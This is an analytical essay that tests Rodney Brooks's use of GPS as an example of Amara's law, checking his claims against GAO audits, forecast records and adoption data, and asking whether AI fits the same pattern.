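# GPS as Rodney Brooks's example of Amara's law, and whether AI fits the pattern

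## What Brooks said about GPS and how to test it

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a US military satellite system that gives position and time to anyone with a receiver. Its first satellites went into orbit in 1978. Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, is the adage that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used GPS to illustrate the law and argued that artificial intelligence (AI) probably fits it too.

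Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT and a founder of iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He posted the first version of his essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), on his blog on 7 September 2017. *MIT Technology Review* ran an edited version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, which is dated 6 October on his author page there. Both versions list seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. The first is the one Amara described, and GPS is Brooks's longest example.

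### How GPS finds a position

A GPS receiver works out where it is from the time that radio signals take to reach it. The signals travel at the speed of light, so each travel time gives a distance to a satellite whose orbit the receiver knows. Three distances would be enough to fix three coordinates (latitude, longitude and height) if all the clocks agreed. They do not. The satellites carry atomic clocks and the receiver has a cheap one, and, as Leick explained in *How do GPS devices work?* (2002), the receiver's clock error falsifies all its distances by the same amount. That makes a fourth unknown, and a fourth satellite supplies the fourth equation. For a satellite at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the equation is:

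measured distance = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, c is the speed of light and b is the time by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. *How GPS Works*, a teaching page, shows that a clock error of one microsecond puts every distance off by about 300 metres, because light travels that far in a microsecond. An error of one nanosecond puts each distance off by about a foot, according to *Invention & Technology*.

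Solving for b also gives the receiver the correct time, to better than a microsecond according to Leick. Every position fix therefore produces the precise time needed for several of the uses that Brooks calls unforeseen, such as keeping the US electricity grid synchronised.

### The claims about GPS

The GPS passage contains five claims that readers can check against the historical record. Brooks's blog version and the version he wrote for the magazine a month later do not agree on all of them. The table compares the two.

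| Claim | Blog version | Magazine version |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | To let the US military place bombs precisely | To let the US military deliver munitions precisely |
| Near-cancellation | It happened again and again; no dates | It happened again and again in the 1980s |
| Early disappointment | GPS showed promise in the 1991 Gulf War, but distrust persisted through the 1990s because it fell short of its early promise | Getting it to work as well as people first expected was a "hard slog"; no mention of distrust in the 1990s |
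| Late military acceptance | General acceptance came only in the early 2000s | Acceptance took several more successes after 1991; no date |
| Present uses | Nobody imagined them when the first satellites went up | Nobody imagined them at first |

The differences matter for the argument. On the blog, Brooks mentions the near-cancellations at the end of a passage about the 1990s, so a reader would naturally take them as a response to poor results in service. If they happened in the 1980s, they came before the first operational use that Brooks mentions and need another explanation. Brooks cites one source for the passage, Greg Milner's book *Pinpoint* (2016), in a footnote on the blog.

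The fifth claim is the broadest. Brooks says GPS is used in his running watch and for navigating aircraft, tracking people on parole, timing high-frequency trades and choosing the seed for each part of a field. He adds that early GPS engineers could not have comprehended how small and cheap the receivers would become. His example fits the second half of Amara's law only if this claim is true, which depends on what people in the 1970s foresaw.

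### Where the law comes from

Nobody seems to have found the document in which Amara first stated his law. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates the statement to 1978, when Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found the date and context unclear and reported what Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, remembered. Saffo expected the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. He also said that Amara thought of the law as an observation, was uncomfortable having it named after him, and was stating crisply an idea that had existed in vaguer forms since the early 1900s.

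An earlier form of the law appeared in print in 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was presumably repeating an existing saying. Unlike Licklider's version, Amara's gives no time spans, and without an original text there is no way to look up how long Amara thought the short run was or what he would have counted as a technology's "effect".

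Ridley reckons that people expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years and too little over its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. This is a rule of thumb that he supports with anecdotes.

### What Brooks claimed about AI

Brooks wrote on his blog that most technologies are overestimated in the short term, in line with Amara's law, but that not all are underestimated in the long term. He thought AI had been overestimated in the 1960s, in the 1980s and "again now", meaning 2017. He wrote that long-term underestimation was "most likely the case for AI". The magazine version is about as cautious, describing AI's long-term prospects as "probably being underestimated".

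He then makes a second, similar-sounding claim, that people also grossly underestimate how long the long term is. He addresses this directly in the seventh mistake he lists, where he says that robots and AI systems take far longer to come into wide use than people inside or outside the field imagine.

Underestimating a technology's effect makes a forecast too low, while underestimating how long the effect will take makes the forecast too high until the technology arrives. Suppose someone in 2017 expected driverless taxis to be everywhere by 2025, and they arrive in 2045 and change cities more than anyone thought. That person underestimated both the delay and the eventual effect, but the forecast is too high on any date from 2025 until the taxis arrive. Brooks's point about timing therefore supports the first half of the law, with the short run extended to decades. Only his point about AI's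 prospects bears on the second half, and the essay's only argument for that point is the comparison with GPS and a handful of other technologies.

A reader who commented under the blog post noticed a related difficulty. The simplest explanation of Amara's two errors is that people forecast along a straight line while the technology follows a curve that starts slowly and then speeds up, so their forecasts are too high at first and too low later. Yet the fifth mistake Brooks lists is "exponentialism", the belief that AI will keep improving at a compounding rate, and he denies that any law governs how often breakthroughs come. He can hold both views, since a technology's effects can accumulate through use even when the underlying research advances irregularly, but he has mostly ruled out the simplest explanation of the law in the case of AI.

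### A test for the law

Amara's law is about forecasts, so testing it requires forecasts that people actually made. Each forecast needs a named forecaster, a date, a measurable quantity and a horizon, which is the time between the forecast and the date it refers to. The forecast error is the forecast value minus the actual value. If the law holds, this error should be positive at short horizons and negative at long ones.

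As an invented example, suppose a planner in 1980 expected 100,000 GPS receivers to be in use by 1990, and the true number was 60,000. The error would be +40,000, an overestimate. If the same planner expected a million by 2010 and the true number was many times that, the error would be negative, and the two forecasts together would fit the law. For costs and completion dates, the sign must be reversed, because a cost forecast that is too high underrates the technology.

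The horizon has to run from the date of the forecast, as Ridley's own column shows. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by 2005 or so the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. This is close to an ideal test case because it has a named forecaster and a date. The forecast was much too low at a horizon of seven years, so on a strict reading it counts against the law. Ridley counts it in favour because he measures from the start of the technology and attributes Krugman's forecast to the gloom that follows the first excitement. Read that way, the law fits almost any forecast, since errors in either direction can be explained by excitement or gloom.

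By this test, Brooks's five claims are weaker evidence than they look. Disappointment suggests that somebody expected more, but it doesn't show who, how much more or by when. A project can also disappoint because Congress cut its budget or a rocket failed, even if the forecast of what it would do once finished was sound. Near-cancellation may even be evidence against the law, because officials who tried to cancel GPS may have thought it would be worth less than it turned out to be. If so, they underestimated it early on, when the law would lead us to expect overestimation. Commanders who were slow to trust a system that worked may also have underestimated it.

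Showing that a use was "unimagined" does not show that anyone underestimated GPS, because a person who never considered GPS watches did not forecast that there would be none. Underestimation requires an estimate, such as a projected number of civilian users or a list of applications that its author thought was complete. A single document from the 1970s that anticipated civilian uses would also be enough to weaken the claim as Brooks words it.

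Besides GPS, Brooks's examples are computing, genome sequencing, solar power, wind power and home delivery of groceries; the blog version adds the blockchain. Most of these are successes, and Brooks picked them in 2017, when he could see how they had turned out. A technology that came to nothing could never appear on such a list as a case of long-run underestimation, but failed technologies would be the most obvious exceptions to the second half of the law.

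Even successful technologies don't all fit the pattern equally well. Brooks describes solar power as a big promise followed by disappointment and then slow recovery. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), recent studies have found that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are too pessimistic. This finding shows that those forecasters underrated the technology, but not that they had overrated it earlier.

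### Why the pattern might hold anyway

The law could still be true for reasons unrelated to how people choose examples. The economist Shane Greenstein offered an explanation in his May 2026 Digitopoly column, *Amara's Law*. He argues that in the short run, designers overlook ordinary obstacles to adopting a working product, such as procurement rules, staff training, incompatible equipment, and departments with different budgets. These obstacles delay adoption, but the delay doesn't mean the technology has failed. In the long run, people overcome them, and the changes accumulate as thousands of firms experiment in parallel and build on each other's results. Nobody forecasts where this process leads because nobody sees all of it.

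Digital music is his most detailed example. MP3 compression worked well from the start, but there were no licences or payment systems for it, and after the legal battles over the file-sharing service Napster, a sensible observer might have written the technology off. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how people make, distribute and pay for music. Greenstein thinks technologists make both errors because they concentrate on the technology and neglect the economic system it enters.

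This account plausibly explains the gap between what a technology can do in a demonstration and how widely people use it, without assuming that anyone was foolish. It shares a weakness with Brooks's list, though, because its examples, digital music and the commercial internet, also succeeded. Greenstein also thinks that the long-run consequences cannot be forecast. If so, there may be few long-range forecasts to score, and the second half of the law only describes what people failed to predict.

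### Evidence from many technologies

A test can avoid hindsight by starting from a list of technologies drawn up in advance. The research firm Gartner has published one since 1995. Its "hype cycle" places new technologies on a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to productive use. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the lists in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Speech recognition, which the 1995 list showed as nearly ready, took decades longer to mature, and "emergent computing" vanished. Among his broader findings, as a networking blog summarized them in *Worth Reading* (2020), are that many technologies die and that observers missed some major ones even as they were becoming mainstream.

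The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide adoption. About six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Others, including cloud computing and, contrary to Brooks, solar power, grew without much of a bust.

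In contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that a study of 151 technologies showed that most pass through all five of Gartner's stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, applied six ranking and index analyses to Gartner's lists for 2008 to 2017. Ten years is a short time in which to follow a technology from first notice to general use, and a technology's place on the curve is Gartner's opinion. The Economist's estimate seems the better guide because it follows what became of the technologies. However, it also relies on Gartner's placements, and the article quotes a researcher who calls the data "vibe-based".

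If the estimate is roughly right, it counts against the law as a general rule. A technology that excites people, disappoints them and never recovers was overestimated in both the short run and the long run. GPS clearly did recover, but its success cannot show that technologies usually recover from disappointment.

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) used sales figures, which are firmer evidence, to check the "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* had picked over the years. The paper came out two months before the magazine ran Brooks's essay. Only four of the picks had passed Funk's threshold of $10 billion in annual or total sales. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had also passed it, three of them with more than $100 billion. So the magazine expected too much of some technologies and overlooked others. Amara's law requires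 both errors to be made about the same technology, and Funk's totals do not show that.

Studies that score dated forecasts are rarer, and most cover forecasts only three to five years ahead. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), reviewed the few that reach further. In one, by Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at eleven years or more. In another, Albright judged 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 and found about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, against less than half in every other field. Long-range forecasts seem to be worse overall, with computing as an exception. But a success rate doesn't distinguish events that arrive ten years earlier than forecast from events that never arrive, and under Amara's law early arrivals should be the more common kind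 of miss at long horizons.

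## GPS before the Gulf War: forecasts, tests and attempts to cancel it

The early history of GPS is useful for testing Amara's law because the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, repeatedly compared what the program's sponsors promised with the progress they made. In April 1973 the Pentagon told the Air Force to merge its satellite navigation project with a rival one from the Navy. A Joint Program Office in California, led by Air Force Colonel Bradford Parkinson, worked out the design, and the Pentagon approved it that December as the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System.

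### What the planners wanted

The Joint Program Office's *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974) sets out three phases of work leading to a system of 24 satellites, eight in each of three orbital planes. In the first phase, four satellites would allow up to three hours of testing a day over selected areas. The second phase would increase the number to nine, enough for worldwide fixes in two dimensions. Ships could use this partial system because their height is already known at sea level, so they need only three satellites in view. The third phase would add the remaining satellites and provide fixes in three dimensions.

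Brooks says GPS had a single original goal, precise bombing. Its planners wrote that the impetus for the system came from the needs of "a broad spectrum of users", and they expected it to save money by replacing specialised equipment. They also listed six demonstrations of its military usefulness. The first was coordinate bombing, in which the crew aims at map coordinates instead of a visible target. The others were landing approaches, aerial refuelling, naval operations, Army land operations and resistance to jamming.

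Parkinson's motto for the programme was closer to Brooks's account: drop five bombs in the same hole, and build a cheap set that navigates. GAO's *Should NAVSTAR Be Used For Civil Navigation?* (1979) likewise said that the military was developing the system "primarily to enhance global weapons delivery". Brooks therefore has the main goal right, but the cheap set was always a serious goal too. In *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan* (1977), Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, reported that the Pentagon's approval in 1973 came with a warning that the programme's future beyond the first phase depended largely on accurate but inexpensive receivers.

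### Civilian users in the original design

The 1974 plan also weakens Brooks's claim that nobody imagined the present uses of GPS. Each satellite was to broadcast a protected signal for the military and a coarser one that anybody could receive. The coarser signal would help military receivers lock on to the protected one, but the Joint Program Office also intended it for "both the military and civil user". Easton's *Was GPS invented at “Lonely Halls”?* lists free worldwide civilian access among the design decisions from a 1973 planning meeting at the Pentagon.

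The civil signal had been part of the GPS design for about ten years by September 1983, when civilian GPS is often said to have begun. That month, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, the Reagan White House offered GPS to civil aircraft once it was working, which it expected in 1988. How accurate the civil signal would be was still undecided. Until about mid-1978, GAO found, people widely assumed that the Pentagon would not degrade the coarse signal, which would give civilians a position to within 100 metres or better. The Pentagon then began to consider degrading it, on the assumption that 400 metres would satisfy most civil aviation. GAO objected that a large reduction in accuracy would remove much of the benefit.

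The same auditors calculated that GPS could have 636,000 civilian users in the United States by 1990. They counted 240,000 aircraft, based on federal aviation projections, and 396,000 boats. For the boats, they took the 1.47% share that already carried comparable radio navigation equipment and applied it to a projected fleet of 26.8 million. This was an estimate of potential users, and it assumed a working system by the mid-1980s. The constellation was still unfinished in 1990, so the estimate was almost certainly far too high for that year. The auditors also mentioned foreign users and users on land, but they didn't estimate the size of either group. The total therefore left out land users, who became the largest group and later included everyone with satellite navigation in a car or phone.

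The evidence better supports Brooks's claim that early engineers could not have comprehended how small and cheap receivers would become. The low-cost set in the 1974 plan filled a standard aircraft electronics case, with the antenna and display separate. Staats gave its cost goal as $25,000. GAO collected estimates of $2,800, $3,620 and $5,765 for a simple civilian version, made by three contractors in the late 1970s. The military misjudged how fast receivers would improve even over a short period. It chose its receiver design in 1985, and GAO (1987) reported that other manufacturers were already advertising smaller, lighter and cheaper sets.

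### Tests that beat the forecasts

Parkinson (2023) told a United Nations committee on satellite navigation that extensive testing by 1979 had confirmed every capability promised in 1973. He has a personal stake in that claim, but the auditors' figures support what he said about accuracy.

The programme office's goal for the first phase was an error of 12 to 20 metres. *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (Staats, 1978) reported that a jet transport had navigated with a mean error of 2.66 metres in November 1977, when ground transmitters were still standing in for most of the satellites. The one satellite then used in the tests produced a signal 80% stronger than the engineers had estimated. A year later, initial tests with three satellites in orbit gave errors of less than 10 metres, according to GAO's *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1979).

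Minn writes in *A Brief History of the Development of the Global Positioning System* that six bombs left only five craters in one bombing trial, and investigators found that two had gone into the same hole. The navigation figures are better evidence, because this was a small sample and it shows how close together the bombs fell, not how close they came to the target.

These results don't fit Amara's law well. Forecasting four or five years ahead, the engineers set their accuracy goal for GPS too low. Parkinson told Science Friday's *How GPS Found Its Way* that the designers had not expected civilians using the coarse signal to match military accuracy, but that inventive users soon came close. By 1987, GAO was also reporting an estimated satellite life of ten years, compared with a design life of seven and a half.

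### Receivers, costs and savings

The sponsors' cost forecasts were less accurate. In December 1973 they expected to develop the system, launch the satellites and run the ground stations until 1986 for $814 million. By February 1978 the estimate had reached $1,745 million. According to the figures in Staats, about seven-tenths of the increase in the first phase came not from misjudgement but from added work, including four extra satellites to support a Navy missile programme. Neither total included the purchase of receivers.

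The Pentagon also told the Senate in 1977 and 1978 that GPS could save the armed forces more than $200 million a year, net, by replacing other navigation systems. When GAO asked for the calculations, officials could not produce any. Meanwhile, the services were improving all four systems that GPS was supposed to replace. GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (February 1980) put the cost of acquiring and maintaining GPS through 2000 at $8.6 billion and concluded that this far exceeded any expected savings. GPS would therefore have to be justified by its accuracy and coverage.

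The forecast for the number of military receivers looks better. In 1977 and again in 1978, the Pentagon projected about 27,000. GAO could not trace them to particular missions or weapons, because the estimate assumed that almost all military aircraft and ships, and some land forces, would use GPS. Yet the purchase plan that GAO examined in 1987 was for almost the same number, 27,157 sets. The delivery dates had changed, however. The Air Force was now spreading its purchases from 1986 to 1999, and it expected to have only about 8% of the sets, or some 2,200, by September 1990.

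### Attempts to cancel the programme

Brooks says the military nearly cancelled GPS repeatedly, and several people who were involved say the same. Parkinson (2023), in *History of the GPS Revolution at 50*, recalls attacks on the budget and "extreme hostility" from the operational Air Force between 1972 and 1978. In his United Nations talk, he added that the Air Force tried to cancel development in 1979 but the Pentagon's civilian leaders overruled it.

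In GPS World's *From we don't need it to we can't live without it*, a former staff member of the House Intelligence Committee recalled several more attempts to cancel GPS, up to the middle or perhaps the end of the 1980s. During one of them, Tom Cooper, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, asked him for reasons to keep it. He replied that GPS let intelligence agencies locate radio transmissions much more accurately. Cooper used this argument among others, and Congress kept the programme.

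The magazine version of Brooks's essay puts the near-cancellations in the 1980s, which is roughly right, although the trouble began earlier. More importantly, the Air Force tried to cancel GPS in 1979, just after the tests had succeeded and long before anyone could be disappointed with it in service.

Its motives were mixed. "It didn't want to spend any more money on it," according to Hughes (2023), in *GPS Almost Ended Before it Began*. That judgement about priorities need not involve a forecast. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, had a different objection. The former committee staff member told GPS World that in the 1980s the command believed it would never use satellites, because an enemy could shoot them down. This was a forecast, and it underestimated GPS. If it was typical of the opposition, the attempts to cancel GPS count against Amara's law.

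These accounts come from supporters of GPS, mostly speaking decades after the program succeeded, but records from the time confirm that the services were reluctant. GAO found them slow to commit to GPS, partly because they preferred navigation systems that did not depend on outside signals and partly because they had other weapons to buy. GAO's *DOD Should Defer Buying New TACAN Equipment and Evaluate Other Alternatives* (1981) criticized Navy and Air Force plans to spend about $49 million over four years on TACAN, a radio beacon system that GPS was due to replace. Officials defended such purchases by saying that the newer TACAN units were more reliable and that aircraft would need them until the changeover to GPS was complete.

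### Why GPS was late

The sponsors were most clearly too optimistic about the schedule. In December 1973 they expected 24 satellites to be in operation by August 1985. According to GPS World's history of the programme's origins, full operational capability was declared on 27 April 1995. Work planned to take less than 12 years had taken more than 21.

The date for having 18 satellites in operation is the easiest to follow because every later schedule includes it. The dates in the table come from the audits of 1979 and 1987 and from GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980).

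| Date of forecast | 18 satellites expected | Slip since previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | August 1984 | – |
| October 1978 | September 1985 | 13 months |
| February 1980 | September 1986 | 12 months |
| Before the *Challenger* accident, January 1986 | December 1988 | 27 months |
| August 1987 | September 1990 | 21 months |

The early delays were mainly technical. Staats traced them to problems with the receivers and the master control station, and then to late deliveries and poor workmanship on the satellites. Money ran short in 1977, but largely because the work was costing more than expected.

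Pentagon civilians made the main cut to the GPS budget in 1979, the same year they saved the programme from the Air Force. According to an unsigned history, *GPS Grows Up (1980–1989)* (2008), the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut $500 million, about 30% of the budget for fiscal years 1981 to 1986. The programme office responded by reducing the constellation from 24 satellites to 18 plus three spares, and by giving the satellites less protection against nuclear and laser attack.

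*GPS Grows Up (1980–1989)* also attributes the loss of the early two-dimensional service planned for 1981 to the cut. That cannot be right, because in April 1978 Staats had already listed the service as deleted. The Strategic Air Command had decided not to install 600 of the first 1,000 low-cost receivers after its performance requirements changed. The price of the remaining sets rose, the programme office dropped them, and nobody was left who needed a service in 1981.

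The last delay in the table followed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sponsors had again been too optimistic, this time about the shuttle. The Air Force had planned to launch all 28 of its operational GPS satellites on it and had to order rockets instead.

The target date for 18 satellites slipped by 73 months in total. Of these, 27 months, a little over a third, fall in the period of the budget cut. If lack of money also explains the 12 months before that, the share rises to about half. Both shares are upper limits, because they assume that technical trouble caused none of the delay in those years. The cut was also connected to the planners' optimism, since it came after the estimated cost of the programme had doubled.

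The receiver delays are clearer evidence of technical optimism. By 1987 receiver development was almost three years behind schedule, and GAO found that the *Challenger* accident had therefore not delayed production further. The 1973 schedule had set the review for starting receiver production for January 1982. GAO's *Global Positioning System* (1991) reported that the Pentagon had postponed its decision on full-rate production to September 1991, because the receivers were still unreliable and officials were re-examining the requirements for them. Even if the satellites had gone up on time, most of the forces that were supposed to use GPS in the 1980s would have had no receivers.

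## GPS since the Gulf War: military acceptance and civilian use

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, GPS was four years away from full operational capability. Its 16 to 19 satellites (sources differ) gave three-dimensional fixes for 18 to 20 hours a day. Troops relied on it anyway. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), land navigation was the most common use of GPS in the war and perhaps the most critical, because tanks and infantry had to cross a desert without landmarks.

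The forces in the Gulf War had far too few GPS receivers. The Air Force had ordered just over 1,000 small sets in 1989, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Evolution of GPS*, and it hurriedly bought more than 8,000 from commercial suppliers. The National Research Council puts wartime purchases at more than 10,000. Some soldiers ordered their own sets from the manufacturers, and some crews taped receivers to their vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. The commercial sets could use only the civil signal, which the Pentagon had been deliberately degrading through selective availability since March 1990 but stopped degrading for the war.

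GPS played a much smaller part in guiding weapons. The Air Force aimed 35 CALCM cruise missiles at key sites in the opening attack, and *CALCM* (1994) describes the missile as the first operational US weapon to navigate by GPS. The Navy's Standoff Land Attack Missile also used GPS. But US aircraft dropped about 250,000 munitions during the war, of which some 210,000 were unguided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The JDAM Revolution* (2006). Brooks says GPS showed promise in 1991, which is fair for bombing, but thousands of soldiers already depended on it for navigation.

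### Did the military distrust GPS in the 1990s?

The military's purchases of receivers suggest that it accepted GPS earlier than Brooks's account implies. On his blog, he says distrust of GPS persisted through the 1990s and general acceptance came only in the early 2000s. After the Gulf War, the Army announced that it would put GPS in all its armoured vehicles, because units that were lost or out of position had been a major cause of deaths from friendly fire. *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997) reported that the Pentagon had bought over 75,000 receivers by the end of fiscal year 1995 and expected to buy nearly 100,000 more by 2005. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996), Congress had also said that after 2000 it would cancel production of any aircraft, ship or armoured vehicle without a GPS receiver.

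Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House, found that US forces already relied heavily on GPS and were deciding their future structure on the assumption that it would be available. Pace and colleagues were concerned that the forces were becoming too dependent on it.

Doubts about GPS-guided weapons are better documented, but most of the evidence predates the war. Designers had been exploring using GPS in short-range missiles since the early 1970s. McLaughlin writes that commanders hesitated because an enemy might jam the signals or shoot down the satellites, and because missiles that homed in on their targets were more accurate. The fear for the satellites was reasonable while the Soviet Union could attack them. In the late 1980s the Air Force and Navy tested bombs with inertial guidance, which works out a bomb's position from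 its movements. Watts (2007) explains in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* that neither service was interested enough to turn the tests into a weapons programme.

The war changed that, because laser-guided bombs had not worked through cloud and dust. In May 1991 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Merrill McPeak, called for a precision weapon that would work in any weather. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using inertial guidance and GPS. It entered service in December 1998.

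The table shows how much the military used JDAMs in the next three campaigns. Watts gives the number of guided bombs for Kosovo and Afghanistan. The totals for those campaigns come from Aviation Week's *Precision* and, less reliably, StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002). Both Iraq figures are from Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

| Campaign | JDAMs | All bombs or munitions | JDAM share |
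|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 650 | about 23,000 | 3% |
| Afghanistan, October 2001 to spring 2002 | about 6,900 | about 22,000 | 31% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 6,542 | 29,199 | 22% |

The share in Kosovo was small because JDAM production had barely started. B-2 bombers used up almost the whole first batch, and the head of Air Combat Command warned during the campaign that the kits might run out. During the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon again worried about running out and paid for a second production line. The share was smaller in Iraq, but the number of JDAMs was similar and the Navy also fired 802 GPS-guided Tomahawk missiles, so the smaller share doesn't suggest a loss of confidence.

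Brooks's date is therefore about right for the large-scale use of GPS-guided bombs, but the main cause of the delay seems to have been slow development and purchasing. Watts reports that senior airmen doubted into the mid-1990s that the United States would ever fight mainly with precision weapons, and that some of the Navy's attack pilots resisted them as late as 2001. This gives Brooks some support, but the doubts applied to guided weapons in general, including laser-guided bombs that didn't use GPS. The military accepted GPS quickly for navigation.

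Early forecasts also underestimated JDAM, contrary to the first half of Amara's law. The programme manager estimated that each kit would cost $40,000, and McPeak refused to pay more than that, but the price in 1995 was $18,000. The services originally planned to buy about 89,000 kits, but by 2006 the plan had grown to about 200,000. The bombs were also considerably more accurate than the official goal of 13 metres.

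### Forecasts of receivers, prices and sales

The forecasts for military receivers fit the law better. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, put potential purchases at about 23,000, and the Pentagon later projected 27,000. Purchases by 1995 were almost three times the Pentagon's projection. But receivers arrived years late, so anyone who expected 27,000 in service during the 1980s would have been far too optimistic. The fit is imperfect because the forecasts gave totals without firm dates.

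The institute predicted an average price of about $25,000 per receiver, but suggested that microelectronics could lower this to about $7,000 if the Pentagon bought nearly 100,000 sets. To reach that number, it proposed giving receivers to more of the ground forces. The military did roughly that, and in a 1993 contract it paid under $1,600 per set. McLaughlin attributes much of the saving to civilian sales, which the institute had not considered.

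Civilian prices followed a similar course. In the late 1970s, contractors estimated that a simple civilian set would cost between $2,800 and $5,765. The first commercial receiver, in 1984, cost $150,000 and took two people to carry. Ten years later, according to McLaughlin, a handheld set cost less than $150. The contractors were too optimistic about the first few years and too pessimistic about the longer run, as Amara's law would predict, although the 1984 receiver may not have been the simple set they had in mind.

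The number of civilian users also grew later than forecast. GAO had calculated that there could be 636,000 in the United States by 1990. McLaughlin reports that civilian users outnumbered military ones by ten to one in 1995. There were 75,000 military receivers, which suggests about 750,000 civilian users. If most of them were in the United States, the total had passed GAO's figure by 1995, and the forecast was at most about five years early. GPS now has hundreds of millions of users, but GAO made no forecast for this later period.

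In the mid-1990s, several publications predicted annual GPS sales of between $8 billion and $9 billion by 2000. McLaughlin gives $8.3 billion, Air & Space Forces Magazine $8.5 billion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* $9 billion. These are probably versions of a single forecast, since all three draw on the RAND study or on the industry council that supplied its projections. The accounts disagree about whether the forecast covered worldwide sales or only the US industry, so checking it would require a sales figure for 2000 that used the forecasters' definition. Even then, the forecast looked only about five years ahead, so it would test only the short-run half of Amara's law.

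In 1996, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña said that most people did not know what GPS was, but that in five years Americans would wonder how they had ever lived without it. He was right that Americans would come to rely on GPS, but probably several years early, judging by when most of the economic benefits arrived.

### How civilian use spread

Selective availability, an error the government deliberately added to the civil signal, limited its accuracy to about 100 metres, which was too inaccurate for car navigation. Surveyors and others got around this with differential GPS, in which a receiver at a precisely known location calculates the error in its GPS position and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. By 1996 the government was also paying to correct the error. The Coast Guard was providing corrections around US harbours, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning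 a wider service.

In March 1996 President Clinton announced that selective availability would end within ten years. The Pentagon switched it off in May 2000, about six years before the deadline. Weeden, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation who reviewed these decisions in September 2025, argues that the 1996 policy had a greater commercial and economic effect than any other US space policy decision. The policy promoted GPS as a world standard and led to additional civil signals.

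Most of the benefits of GPS depended on other technologies as well as better accuracy. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a study by the research institute RTI, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that GPS had brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. About 90% of this came after 2010, once smartphones, small cheap electronics and fast wireless networks were widely available. That was more than 30 years after the first launch, so this part of the history supports Brooks's point about how long the long term can be.

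The estimate measures how much better off people were with GPS than they would have been with the older navigation and timing systems. O’Connor and colleagues recommend treating it as a rough order of magnitude and give a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. About half of the total, $686 billion, comes from telecommunications, where networks use GPS time to stay synchronised and carry more data. Managing vehicle fleets accounts for $325 billion, and location services on phones and other personal devices for $216 billion.

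GPS brought negligible benefit to shipping and boating, because sailors already had adequate alternatives. Yet GAO had projected that boats would make up more than 60% of civilian users in 1990. GAO was right that boaters would use GPS, but most of the value came from other uses.

### Which uses did people foresee?

Brooks's claim that nobody imagined the present uses of GPS is wrong for aircraft navigation, which was planned from the start. The Institute for Defense Analyses also expected new uses. In a 1975 report on the military potential of GPS, it described most of the interesting new applications as "in an embryo stage" and thought they might take 10 to 15 years to develop. McLaughlin calls the remark prophetic. The estimate was nearly right for weapons, since GPS-guided missiles were first used in combat 16 years later. The remark is a counterexample to both halves of Amara's law,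 because the institute did not expect quick results but did expect GPS to grow beyond its first uses.

The evidence for Brooks's other examples is mixed:

- **Surveying.** Surveyors were using differential GPS by the late 1980s, before the constellation was complete. The institute had considered the same technique in 1975, but for landing aircraft. It is unclear whether anyone had surveying in mind by 1978. The benefit to 2017 was $48 billion, which O’Connor and colleagues consider especially large for the size of the profession.
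- **Farming.** Farmers were navigating their fields with GPS by 1996. Planting by GPS needs accurate positions and suitable farm machinery, and a forecast of it from the 1970s would be impressive. The benefit was about $6 billion.
- **Power grids.** Engineers knew that every GPS receiver would also produce accurate time, so this use required no new capability from the satellites. That doesn't show that they thought of power grids. The benefit was about $16 billion.
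- **Financial trading.** This is a weak example of a large effect, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Traders use GPS time because it is reliable and available everywhere, but it is far more precise than they need and they could have used other sources.
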